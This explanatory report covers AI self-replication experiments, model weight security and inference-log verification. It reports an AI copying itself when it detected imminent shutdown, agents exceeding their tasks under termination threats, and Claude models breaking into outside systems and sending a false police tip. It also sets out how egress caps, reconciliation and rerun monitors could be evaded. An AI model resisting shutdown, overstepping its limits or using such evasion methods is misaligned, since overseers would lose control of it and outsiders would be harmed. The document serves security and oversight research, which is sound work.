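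Kimwolf, a criminal network of hijacked devices, once included more than two million machines, many of them boxes of this type. 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives the researchers' estimate that this many devices could run about 133,000 copies of the model at once, with a combined output similar to 40 NVIDIA H100 chips, or five ordinary GPU servers. Such a system would be very hard to remove but would have little computing power for its size.

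Another experiment tested whether a small model can get a second model running on unfamiliar hardware, where ordinary malware tends to fail. Qwen3.5-9B, which has nine billion parameters, had to install Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on nine types of hardware, including a Mac and a computer with a gaming graphics card. It succeeded on eight.

The researchers also let the model leave notes for its successors about what had gone wrong and what it had tried. Without notes, it succeeded in 45% of attempts, compared with 61% to 84% in later generations that had them. The weights stayed the same and only the notes changed, so two copies with identical weights can differ considerably in what they can do, and a check that identifies the weights would not reveal the difference. Advice from a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, did not help. According to 华尔街见闻, the small model was too confused by its problems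 to ask useful questions.

Only the last experiment involved spreading. Zhou and Freeman set up eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices, put a worm on one of them, and told it to find the others and install a working model on each. When the worm was controlled by GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, it reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the fifth. Smaller models could do many of the steps but made mistakes when doing them in sequence.

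GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server throughout and installed a different model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the devices, so it did not copy itself. Whoever controlled that server could have stopped the spread by switching it off. The researchers expect a future replicator to have no such central off switch.

The devices were also easy to get into by design, since their remote-access port required no login. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that this was a main point of criticism from Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system. Kurtzer also objected that the researchers' own software had launched the AI programs and that the programs had explicit orders to spread. "The experiment was engineered to succeed," he wrote, and he argued that it had still failed to demonstrate what the headline claimed.

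Kurtzer is right that no model in the study replicated by itself without a data center, and Zhou and Freeman do not dispute this. They call the results an upper bound because of the open port, and Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, quotes them as writing, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator." But success was not guaranteed, since the smaller models failed under the same easy conditions in which GLM-5.2 succeeded. The experiment measured whether a model can carry out a long installation job repeatedly, and it provides almost no evidence about whether one could get into devices that people have secured.

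The headline rests on Zhou and Freeman's projection that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer will match GLM-5.2 on this test by the end of 2026 if small models keep improving at their past rate. As of early December, no published repeat of the test seems to have shown whether they will. Palisade's result makes the projection plausible, because Qwen3.6-27B, which is below the size limit, had already completed the whole process in a third of its attempts, even though it had to break in first. However, the machines it used had powerful GPUs, which make a model easier to install and let it run at a normal speed.

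Even if the projection comes true, the hardware problem remains. A model with 30 billion parameters takes up 15 GB at four bits per parameter, so it would have to be spread over many TV boxes and would run slowly. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of infected devices to take days to double.

A model that fits on one such device is much less capable. Saxton, who writes about AI security, put a one-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 on a small computer with 4 GB of memory that also controls the lights at home. It ran at a comfortable 13 tokens per second. The model was instructed to operate only three devices and refuse requests for any others, but it issued a command to switch on a garage light that did not exist. The four-billion-parameter version needed about 3.6 GB of memory, and the computer had only 3 GB free. This was a small test, with six prompts on one evening, but it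 illustrates that, for now, a household device can run either a weak model alone or a tiny part of a useful one.

### Whose weights were copied

The experiments that went through the whole process differ in which model was in charge and which weights it copied.

| Experiment | Model in charge | Weights it copied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | 32 open-weight systems | Its own | 11 systems succeeded, with ten trials each |
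| Palisade Research | Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 33% of attempts |
| Palisade Research | Claude Opus 4.6 | A Qwen model's | 81% of attempts |
| Guan and colleagues, main runs | Open-weight model for one GPU | None, only agent files | 20.4 of 33 machines on average |
| Guan and colleagues, GPU test | Open-weight model for one GPU | Its own | 22 of 32 attempts |
| Zhou and Freeman | GLM-5.2 on a separate server | Llama 3.1 8B's | All eight devices in four of five trials |

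In every row where weights moved, the weights were publicly downloadable. The evidence is therefore strongest for case C, an open-weight model on rented or compromised GPUs. Models have completed each step of this case in tests, including the break-in, and Qwen3.6-27B has completed all of them in a single run. For case D, a small model on consumer devices, researchers have demonstrated the steps separately but not together.

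There is much less evidence about whether a closed-weight frontier model could leave its developer's data center, which is how case A would turn into case B. None of these experiments asked a frontier model to take its own weights from a protected system. The closest test was the part of RepliBench in which models tried to move a set of weights past security measures, and the more realistic defenses held in 2025. Models have improved greatly since then. Claude Opus 4.6 clearly can install a model on a machine it has broken into, so the protection of the weights, more than any lack of ability, may be what keeps such a model from copying itself.

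### Ability and inclination

In nearly all of these tests, the researchers told the agent to replicate. The results therefore show what a model can do when instructed, but not whether it would try to copy itself without being asked.

The distinction between a model copying itself when instructed and doing so unprompted offers little reassurance about open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can give the instruction. Guan and colleagues assume a human attacker who does this and then leaves the worm to run on its own. A model's own inclination to copy itself matters more inside a developer's data center, where the people instructing it mostly want it to stay there.

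Pan and colleagues included one scenario in which no one told the system to copy itself. While working on an unrelated task, the system came across signs that people were about to shut it down. In some trials, it then copied itself to another device so that it could keep pursuing its long-term goal. The researchers present these trials as successful cases, which show that the behavior can occur but not how often it would in ordinary use. In another scenario, systems found ways to survive a shutdown command, but the researchers had told them to avoid being terminated, so the results show only that the systems were able to do it.

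Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, tested for excess copying in more ordinary work. They gave 21 models realistic jobs, such as balancing the load on an online service, where starting additional copies can be legitimate, and measured how far the agents went beyond what the job required. More than half the models exceeded the study's risk threshold under pressure, for example from a threat of termination. This is less serious than escape, because an agent that starts too many copies with the tools its operator provided leaves them on machines the operator can list. But it suggests that an agent could make unplanned copies through poor judgment about an ordinary task, without trying to escape.

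AISI drew a gloomier conclusion from the wider research of the time, citing experiments in which models tried to disable oversight or exfiltrate their weights to preserve their goals or values. It inferred that a lack of ability may do more than a lack of motivation to stop models from doing this in the real world. Its own benchmark gives some evidence against this, since some models declined replication tasks or left out the parts that seemed dubious. Both kinds of behavior come from artificial scenarios, and some of the models noticed that the scenarios were artificial. How often a current frontier model would try to copy itself during normal work is unknown, and a rate too low to show up in a few hundred trials could still matter for a model that runs millions of times a day.

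### Outside the laboratory

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of a model setting up a working copy of itself on an outside machine except in an experiment someone had arranged. The closest events are the 2026 incidents in which models under test got into real computer systems. OpenAI's model attacked Hugging Face's servers, and Claude models entered outside systems during security evaluations after being told that they were in a simulation with no internet access. According to the news site Common Dreams, Anthropic said that in the cases it first disclosed, Claude had neither exfiltrated itself nor deliberately tried to escape its test environment. The company attributed those cases to a mistake in how the tests were set up.

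Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' activity for similar events. An automated scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. This is good evidence about the activity those transcripts cover, although it depends partly on one Claude model judging the behavior of others. The search could not have found a copy running on someone else's hardware, because such a copy would not send its transcripts to Anthropic. Only open-weight models have copied their own weights in these experiments, and nobody has comparable records of those models' activity to search.

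## Weight security: keeping the weights in known places

Unlike the open-weight models that copied themselves in experiments, a closed-weight model can run elsewhere only after its file gets past the developer's defenses, known as weight security. These defenses also reduce the number of locations the developer has to track. A developer that permits copies in five places can check those five and treat a copy anywhere else as a sign of trouble.

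Such defenses have failed before. RAND (2024) found that at least one leading model had already leaked beyond recall, and possibly a second.

### RAND's five security levels

Later work on weight security mostly uses the levels that RAND defined in that study. RAND interviewed 32 specialists from AI companies, the security industry and government, and listed 38 methods of stealing weights in nine categories, ranging from stolen passwords and unpatched software to bribery, hidden devices and an armed break-in. Most of the 38 methods have already worked against real organizations.

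Many of these routes are independent of each other, so a strong defense against one does not make up for a weak defense against another. Excellent software security, for example, does little to stop a bribed employee. One of the 38 routes is an extra copy of the data in a less secure place, so an incomplete inventory of copies is also a security weakness.

RAND defined its five levels by the attackers that each should stop, and gave examples of the measures needed.

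| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | What it requires for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic encryption and a record of who had access |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Storage on servers only, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and disgruntled employees | A few central storage sites, and several people's approval for each new copy |
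| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hacking groups | Separate machines with hardware limits on outgoing data |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, except for serving customers |

The step from SL2 to SL3 is the important one for the inventory. At SL2, researchers may copy weights to another internal server without anyone recording it, as long as that server meets the same security rules. SL3 forbids this, and each authorized copy leaves a record. A developer below SL3 may therefore have good security by ordinary business standards and still not know where all its copies are.

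The specialists mostly agreed about the lower levels but not about the higher ones. Some thought SL3 was enough against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number of staff with access fell to the low tens, while others considered this unnecessary or impractical.

### Protecting weights in storage, in transit and in use

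Restricting access and requiring two people's approval work best together. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of taking over any one authorized person's account, independently of the others. If 20 people can each copy the weights alone, the attacker has a 64% chance of getting at least one account. Requiring two people to approve each copy reduces the attacker's chance of success to 26%, because the attacker needs two accounts. If two people must approve and only five are authorized, it falls to about 2%. RAND's SL3 example allows 20 people to make copies and requires a senior executive to be among those who approve each one.

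Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the controls the company uses on access to its model weights. An employee who needs access must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission expires automatically. This stops a thief who has stolen one password, and it gives the security team a short list of approved sessions to check other activity against.

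Encryption protects the weights in storage and in transit. Someone who steals a disk or taps a cable gets only scrambled data, unless they also have the key. But GPUs cannot practically compute on encrypted weights, so the system has to decrypt them before use. An intruder who controls the computer at that moment may be able to read them.

Confidential computing is meant to close this gap. The chip has a protected area that the rest of the computer cannot read and a secret key built in by the manufacturer. When the chip starts, it records which software it has loaded and signs that record with its key, producing what is called an attestation. The developer's system sends data only if the signature is valid and the software is on an approved list. The chip then decrypts the weights inside the protected area and releases only the model's answers. Some proposals for compute tracking also use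 attestation to establish a chip's location.

This would stop a dishonest administrator, or a hacker with full control of the surrounding computer. The specialists RAND consulted overwhelmingly favored it, although in 2024 they considered the GPU versions immature. RAND also wanted protection against physical attacks, which those versions lacked. In March 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues found in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* that commercial products still excluded such attacks from their guarantees, so the guarantees don't cover an attacker who can open the server. Attestation also doesn't show that the approved software is harmless. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker might get data out by combining several operations, each approved by itself.

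### Egress limits

An egress limit caps how much data may leave a data center in a given time. It suits weights because they are much larger than most things worth stealing. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* points out that a strict enough limit could work even if an attacker had taken over every inference server, because the attacker would still have to get the weights out of the data center.

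The time needed to copy a model's weights out is the size of the file divided by the speed of the connection. A 2 TB model is 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, so copying it at one gigabit (10⁹ bits) per second takes 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. Under a cap of 1 GB a day, it takes 2,000 days. One of RAND's examples for SL5 is a cap of 50 GB a month for an isolated network.

| What leaves | Size | At 1 Gbit/s | Cap of 1 GB a day | Cap of 50 GB a month |
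|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trillion-parameter model, two bytes per parameter | 2 TB | 4.4 hours | 2,000 days | 1,200 days |
| The same model at four bits | 500 GB | 67 minutes | 500 days | 300 days |
| 27-billion-parameter model at four bits | 13.5 GB | 2 minutes | 14 days | 8 days |
| Text files that define one OpenClaw agent | 50 KB | Under a millisecond | 4 seconds | 3 seconds |

Under the same cap, the 13.5 GB model could be copied out in two weeks, while a frontier model would take years. A developer could protect the smaller model equally well only by lowering the cap to about 7 MB a day, which would leave little room for ordinary work. RAND warned that such limits may become untenable if much smaller models gain dangerous abilities.

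Compression reduces the amount of data a thief has to take. RAND advised developers to assume that a thief would take four-bit weights and might need only part of the file. It therefore recommended setting limits on outgoing data as if the model were at most a tenth of its actual size. In its SL4 example, no more than 5% of the size of the weights may leave each year. At that rate, stealing the whole file would take 20 years, but stealing a tenth of it would take two.

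Even a tenth may be too generous. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) estimates that compression might make attacks that used to need months feasible in days. A thief can compress the weights more than a company serving customers can, because the company needs a file that its GPUs can use quickly, while the thief can accept one that takes a lot of work to unpack.

The other difficulty is that the cap has to be high enough to let legitimate traffic through. *Text compression can help secure model weights*, a forum post, estimates that OpenAI generates about 1 TB of text a day and that a frontier model is about the same size. A cap at the level of normal traffic would delay a thief by only about a day. One commenter objected that OpenAI would surely notice if every customer request failed for 24 hours. This is a good objection to the one-day figure, but a patient thief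 could use only the spare capacity. A cap 20% above a normal load of 1 TB a day would leave 200 GB a day to spare, enough to move 2 TB in ten days without displacing any customer's answers.

The post proposes compressing the text before it leaves. If this reduced the traffic to a tenth, the cap could also fall to a tenth, and the same theft would take 100 days. An attacker could also disguise weights as ordinary answers, which is a problem for inference logging. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) addresses this by checking whether the model really produced each token.

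A cap of 1 GB a day is therefore plausible for a research cluster whose results are mostly short, but not for a data center that serves the public. Each extra site also increases the total amount of data that can leave. An attacker with access to ten sites, each holding the same weights and capped separately at 1 GB a day, could extract 2 TB in 200 days.

RAND's specialists argued heatedly about output limits. Some thought them very useful and cheap, others ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. Judging by the figures above, each side may be right about a different type of site. In 2025, Anthropic introduced what it called preliminary egress controls. *Activating ASL3 protections* reported that these controls had already forced the company to find out how data was leaving its systems, which made intrusions easier to detect. This benefit doesn't depend on a very low limit.

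### The SL5 standard and developers' present security

RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5. The *SL5 Standard* is meant to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029. A nonprofit task force produced it, with contributions from OpenAI's chief information security officer (CISO) and Anthropic's deputy CISO. The preliminary draft has 43 controls in ten families, such as access control, personnel security and supply chains. It focuses on what takes years to prepare, including buildings and chip designs, so that a developer could later switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

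In the proposed design, the developer's whole research network has no connection to the outside world. It contains smaller "weight enclaves", each in a single building, which hold the most sensitive models. Only tested and signed programs may run in an enclave. AI systems can still write and run experiments elsewhere on the network, in confined environments. Hardware caps the data leaving each enclave, and larger transfers must travel on encrypted physical media.

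Thiergart and colleagues have not yet decided how low the cap should be, and they note that the cap works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that need to cross the boundary. The design would make an inventory much easier to keep, since the weights would be in a few known buildings and any large transfer would involve people carrying disks. But it has no public connections, so it provides no way to serve a model to customers. In a 2025 talk, Thiergart still listed as an open question whether any inference could continue at SL5.

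Developers do not publish ratings of their own security, so evidence of their current level is indirect and mostly old. In the same talk, Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, that a few might have begun on SL4, and that some were well behind. If that estimate was right, many developers were near the point where RAND's framework starts to require a controlled set of copies.

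Nevo, who also worked on the RAND study, wrote in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the most capable states. Nevo also criticized the promises companies had made by 2025. Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that would substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI had committed to no specific security measures even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

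Anthropic had made more than 100 security changes by May 2025, and 5.2% of its staff worked on security or related tasks. It designed these protections to stop criminal groups and ordinary employees, but not states that target the company specifically.

Security has probably improved since. An Anthropic spokesperson said in November 2026 that the company had delayed training a recent model to allow for more security (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). But in March 2026 a task force was still drafting requirements for 2028, which is good evidence that no developer had reached SL5 by that March.

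### Three events of 2026

AI agents have already got into a leading developer's systems from outside. In October 2026, eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* reported that researchers at Cathedral, a security startup, had sent agents in through third-party software. Cathedral said the agents took less than 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details. It said no model weights, source code or conversations were exposed, and that Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules of Anthropic's program for reporting security flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

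According to Anthropic, the weights therefore stayed where they were. This is consistent with a design that separates office systems from the machines that hold weights, although it is unclear how hard the agents tried to get from one to the other. Internal messages can also help an attacker who returns later, for example by showing who approves access.

On October 9, police arrested an OpenAI engineer whom they accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The engineer has pleaded not guilty. TechSpot, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. A microphone could hardly capture weights, but it could record people discussing ideas. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, note that a short conversation or a few lines of code can convey some of the techniques that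 make a model better. Egress limits do not prevent this kind of leak. It could help someone else build a similar model that is not on the developer's inventory, even though it does not create another copy of the original.

In November, more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills, a reporter at Axios, that the companies' unreleased models had become difficult, "if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests". This could mean anything from ignoring instructions to breaking out of a test environment, and it is not publicly known whether any weights moved. The sources were anonymous, but their number and the events at Hugging Face earlier in the year make the general claim credible. Some people at the two companies have proposed keeping future frontier models for internal use, though the Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model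 internal doesn't make it safe." Internal use would reduce the number of sites holding weights and the traffic leaving them, but it would also put the most capable models to work inside the perimeter.

### When the adversary is the model

RAND's levels describe human attackers, who have budgets and careers and need to break in. Thiergart argued that developers should instead treat their models as a new type of insider threat. A research agent starts with an account, network access and a task that explains a lot of unusual activity. These are most useful for stealing the weights if the agent works near them, for example by maintaining the inference servers.

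Anthropic's 2025 protections did not cover "sophisticated insiders", its term for people who have or can request access to systems that process weights. An agent with the same access would belong in that group, so the protections would have been weakest against the agents best placed to take the weights.

Many protections against insiders work by choosing trustworthy people and deterring the rest. The *SL5 Standard* includes background checks and interviews, and RAND suggests telling employees that the company will prosecute anyone who tampers with sensitive files. Neither has an obvious equivalent for a model, which has no criminal record to check or career to lose. Developers can test a model's behavior, but it may behave differently when it detects a test.

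Two-person approval assumes that the reviewers judge independently. Suppose each would wrongly approve one harmful request in 100. If their mistakes are independent, both will approve one in 10,000. If they are two instances of the same model and always make the same mistakes, one in 100 still gets through. Anthropic said in 2025 that Claude was already helping to review routine code changes, mainly in less sensitive files. This is a sensible use of people's time as long as a person still reviews anything that affects access to the weights.

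Rules about approved software have a similar weakness, since they depend on an honest programmer to write the software and a competent reviewer to understand it. When an agent writes the code that handles the weights, the rules rely on the honesty of the agent they are meant to restrict. If the agent also administers the system, it may be able to change the access list, the logs and any limit that exists only in software.

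Physical limits hold up better. A cable's capacity is the same whoever is sending the data, and RAND's SL4 measures include logs that nobody can edit, because the hardware allows data to flow in only one direction. Part of the value of an egress limit is that a stolen model will be outdated by the time the last of it arrives. That matters to a company or a state that wants a competitive model, but it might not matter to a model that was trying to preserve itself.

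Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their first draft contains no measures specific to misaligned models, though they expect defenses against such models to overlap substantially with defenses against states. The enclaves would still help, because they keep agent-written code away from the machines that hold the weights. For SL4, RAND also recommends that the security team test whether the isolation holds by placing software inside the protected area and having it try to copy itself and contact the internet.

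No such test can show that a more capable system would fail too. Thiergart thinks that no design could contain a superintelligent system indefinitely, but that strong containment would give people time to find something better.

### The four cases

In case A, where a frontier model starts an extra instance in its developer's data center, an egress limit would not stop it because the weights do not leave. The useful measures control which programs can load the weights. In an enclave that runs only signed software, the model would need someone to approve its new program, or it would need to misuse an approved one. At SL2, it might need only permission to use another server.

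Weight security can prevent case B but can rarely undo it. Once a frontier model is on outside hardware, whether the thief also obtained the key matters most, because an encrypted file cannot run without it. The developer's egress records remain useful after a suspected theft. If they are complete and show only 10 GB of unexplained traffic over the model's lifetime, a copy of several hundred gigabytes cannot have left over the network.

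The weights of the open-weight models in case C are already public, so RAND excluded these models from its study. Confidential computing may even make them harder to find, because it prevents the owner of a machine from seeing what a customer runs on it. A cloud provider that offers it would have to require attestation to learn which software is running.

Weight security also cannot help in Case D, because the small model on a home computer is likewise a public file. A developer that kept a model of this size closed would have to rely on access controls and encryption, because 13.5 GB fits on almost any phone or memory stick.

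## Inference logging: knowing what each instance does

Weight security can keep a model's files in known places, but a server authorized to hold the weights can still run an unapproved instance, and an approved instance can do things its operators never intended. A developer needs inference logs to detect either problem. The serving system writes these records each time someone uses the model.

### What a log contains

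A detailed log entry records the account that sent the request, the time, the model version and the machine that ran it. It also includes the input and output text and any tool calls, in which the model uses another program to run a command or open a web page. Rerunning the request later to check the entry also requires the sampling settings, including the random seed that helped determine which words the model produced.

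An organization can log only what passes through its own computers. A model provider runs the inference server, so its log shows the commands an agent proposed and the results that the agent's software sent back in the next request. But the provider cannot confirm from this log that the reported results are accurate. The effects of a command appear in the logs of the machine where it ran, which usually belongs to the customer. If the customer reaches the model through a cloud company, that company may hold the inference log, and the model's developer may see little of it.

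Prompts can contain medical records, contracts or a company's source code, so customers want providers to delete them quickly. About 30 days has been a common default for business customers, and some negotiate terms under which the provider stores no text after it has answered. But the European Union's AI Act requires logs from systems it classes as high-risk to be kept for at least six months. A provider that deletes the text usually keeps the account, time and number of tokens for billing. These billing records are enough to check how much computing the requests should have used, but not to rerun a request or find out what an agent did. When a developer uses a model internally, it has no customers' privacy to protect and can keep everything indefinitely.

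### Comparing computing time with the log

An instance that bypasses the logging software leaves no entries, but it still keeps GPUs busy. Reconciliation checks for such instances by comparing the computing time the hardware reports with the time the logged requests should have taken.

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer runs one model on 100 identical servers. Tests show that each server can read 50,000 input tokens or write 5,000 output tokens per second. One day's log lists 108 billion input tokens and 21.6 billion output tokens.

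| Step | Calculation | Server-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Time to read the logged inputs | 108 billion ÷ 50,000 per second | 600 |
| Time to write the logged outputs | 21.6 billion ÷ 5,000 per second | 1,200 |
| Time that the log explains | 600 + 1,200 | 1,800 |
| Busy time that the hardware reports | Measured | 1,900 |
| Gap | 1,900 − 1,800 | 100 |
| Normal gap | 3% of 1,800 | 54 |
| Unexplained time | 100 − 54 | 46 |

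Some gap is normal, because servers also load weights, restart after failures and run tests. On closely supervised days, the developer measured a gap that averaged 3% of the logged time and typically varied by 18 server-hours from day to day. The unexplained 46 server-hours are about 2.6 times that variation, which is a good reason to investigate but not proof of a problem.

The next step is to break the gap down by server. If every server shows a little extra time, the speed estimates are probably wrong, perhaps because the day's requests were unusually long. If 98 servers look normal and the other two were busy for 24 hours with only one hour of logged work each, someone should find out what those two were running. The 46 missing server-hours are a small share of the data center's total, but at full speed the two servers could have written about 830 million tokens in that time, as much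 as 200 agents working nonstop for 23 hours at 50 tokens per second each.

A system could keep its daily use small enough to be hidden by normal variation. Suppose it used five server-hours a day, enough for 90 million tokens, and spread them evenly over all the servers. If the daily variation is random and the developer knows the normal gap exactly, the accumulated excess would take about four months to reach three times the expected variation in the running total.

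Reconciliation also needs a measurement that the unapproved instance cannot alter. An agent that administers a server may be able to change what its software reports, so a power meter or a separate monitoring chip is a better source. The agent could add false log entries to account for the extra computing time. But if someone checks the logged answers, the false entries must contain answers the model would really have produced, and producing them takes computing time. No developer appears to have published the results of a reconciliation, so its accuracy in a real data center is unknown.

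### Rerunning logged requests

Inference verification means rerunning a sample of logged requests on a trusted machine to check that the stated model produced the stated output. *DiFR* (2025), by Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, frames this as a choice between two hypotheses. Either the provider followed an agreed specification of the weights, numerical precision, sampling settings and seed, and any differences in the rerun come from harmless numerical noise, or the provider departed from that specification, for example by running another model.

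The seed makes the check possible. A model gives every possible next token a score, and many systems add randomness to make the text less repetitive. They pick the token *i* with the largest value of *lᵢ*/*T* + *gᵢ*, where *lᵢ* is its score, *T* controls how varied the text is, and *gᵢ* is a random number calculated from the seed. With the same weights, input and seed, a verifier should get the same token.

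Rerunning a model on the same input sometimes gives a different output, because computers round numbers and the order of additions affects the rounding. With three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. GPUs may group their additions differently from one run to the next. If two tokens have final values of 2.31 and 2.30, a rounding error of this size can reverse their order.

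One changed token would normally change the rest of the text. The verifier avoids this by feeding the logged answer through the model and checking each token given the ones before it. According to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, by Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, a model typically processes existing text three to ten times as fast as it writes new text. Rerunning 1% of requests this way would therefore add less than 1% to the computing bill.

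*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) reports that when four open-weight models were rerun honestly, between 0.4% and 1.75% of tokens differed, and 41% to 87% of answers contained at least one difference. A single mismatch is therefore almost no evidence of wrongdoing. A mismatch is more informative when the winning token had a wide lead over the runner-up. Less than 0.1% of tokens differed where the lead was widest, compared with roughly 10% to 40% where the top two tokens were closest.

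A swapped model is easier to recognize because it causes differences throughout the text. Rinberg and colleagues report that the DiFR test could distinguish a model from its own four-bit version almost perfectly after 300 tokens. A variant needs only two tokens, but the provider has to record a compact summary of the model's internal calculations. An older method, TOPLOC, also compares internal values, but a dishonest provider could write any text and calculate matching values afterwards. Cryptographic proofs would give the strongest guarantee without a rerun, but they take hundreds to thousands of seconds per token for models of the Llama 2 generation.

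These tests are mainly useful to an overseer for catching a server that runs a retrained or otherwise altered model under an approved name. A 1% sample is enough if the altered model stays in use, since the sample has a 95% chance of including at least one of 300 altered answers, though only a 1% chance of including any particular answer.

### Leaks through ordinary answers

Verification can also reinforce egress limits at a data center that serves the public. An attacker who controls an inference server could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary answers by slightly changing the word choice. A rerun can detect these changes because the answers no longer match what the seed would produce. For one model with 30 billion parameters, Rinberg and colleagues calculated that their check would limit hidden data to less than 0.5% of the traffic. Stealing 1 TB would then take more than 200 days instead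 of about one.

The paper gives the false-positive rate as below 1% in one place and as 0.01% in another. The difference matters because its rule judges one token at a time. If errors were independent, a rate of 0.01% would wrongly flag about 5% of honest 500-token answers, and a rate of 1% would flag 99% of them.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the rule as an alarm that went off at the first token it classed as dangerous. Within 250 answers, the alarm went off on at least 98% of honest traffic streams, and it missed the simpler of their two attacks entirely. Rinberg and colleagues had not specified how to combine evidence over time, so this tested one way to use their rule, though an obvious one.

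The newer method adds up weak evidence over many answers. In a simplified version with invented numbers, suppose that at most 10% of honest answers contain a mismatch that noise does not easily explain. The monitor starts with a score of 1, which it multiplies by 5.5 after an answer with such a mismatch and by 0.5 after one without. On honest traffic, the average factor is then at most 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1. The score therefore behaves like the money of a gambler who starts a fair game with $1 and has at most a 0.5% chance of ever reaching $200. An alarm set at 200 has the same limit on its chance of ever going off falsely, however long the monitoring lasts. If an attack raises the share of answers with a mismatch to half, the score typically reaches 200 after about ten answers.

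The real monitor runs seven such scores, each for a different size of mismatch, and averages them. Its chance of ever giving a false alarm is at most 1%, allowing for errors in measuring the normal rate. For each of the four models, it caught an attacker who did not know the seed in all 1,000 simulated streams, after a median of 6 to 14 answers, and gave no false alarms.

An attacker who knew the seed could make its changes look more like noise. Against this attacker, the monitor always caught a leak of 0.026 bits per token on Qwen3-32B, after a median of 85 answers. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, where honest reruns differ more, it never caught a leak of 0.030 bits per token within 250 answers.

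That leak is slow for weights but fast for small secrets. A service that produces 1 TB of text a day, or roughly 250 billion tokens, would leak a little under 1 GB a day at 0.03 bits per token, even if the attacker controlled every server. At that rate, a four-bit copy of a trillion-parameter model would take about a year and a half to leak. But a 256-bit encryption key would leak in only about 8,500 tokens, and a thief who already had an encrypted copy of the weights would need only the key to decrypt them.

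The false-alarm guarantee holds only while the prompts, the model and the serving software resemble those used for calibration, so a developer that updates its software weekly would have to recalibrate often. The trusted machine also needs a copy of the weights, which adds a location to the inventory.

A more basic limitation, which Rinberg and colleagues note, is that verification catches a server that changes the model's answers but offers no protection if the model itself reveals its weights as part of its normal behavior. If an agent could read the weight file and chose to copy parts of it into its answers, those answers would still be exactly the text that its weights, input and seed produce. A rerun would confirm every token, and only someone who examined the content would notice the leak.

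### Recording an action and noticing it

Even a complete and accurate log is useful only if someone looks at it in time. In 2026, Anthropic repeatedly found serious actions by its Claude models in records it had held for weeks or months.

| What Claude did | When | When Anthropic found it | What led to the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke into outside systems (early Claude Opus 4.6) | January | August | Gathering transcripts for an outside review |
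| Broke into the systems of three organizations (three models) | From April | July 24 | A search prompted by OpenAI's report on Hugging Face |
| Sent a false tip to the police (Claude Haiku 4.5) | July 18 | September 28 | Anthropic's own test logs |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the search that began after OpenAI disclosed its models' attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs, starting on July 23, and had identified all three incidents by the next day. The evidence had gone unnoticed for up to three months until this search. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three affected organizations, and neither had detected the activity themselves.

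Before July, Anthropic generally ran automated reviews after the fact and on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The three incidents involved six runs. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of them, and even a sample of 14,000 would have had less than an even chance. Sampling works much better for common behavior. In tests of Claude Mythos 5 by the UK's AI Security Institute, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). A random sample of five of those 43 runs would have had a 71% chance of including at least one of the nine.

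The January incident went unnoticed for longer because Anthropic lacked a complete list of the relevant records. Its July search covered the transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. In September, Anthropic reported that this search had left out a set of runs that also had access. It widened the search to 481 million transcripts only after that. The inventory problem can therefore arise within a single company, and with logs as well as weights.

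The false police tip began when Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page concerned an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia, and Claude filled in the police department's form, claiming to have seen someone who matched a description. Claude's instructions ruled out logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive but did not forbid submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). A monitor that looked only for breaches of the instructions might therefore have missed the tip. The wider search for break-ins might have missed it too, since sending a form is not a break-in.

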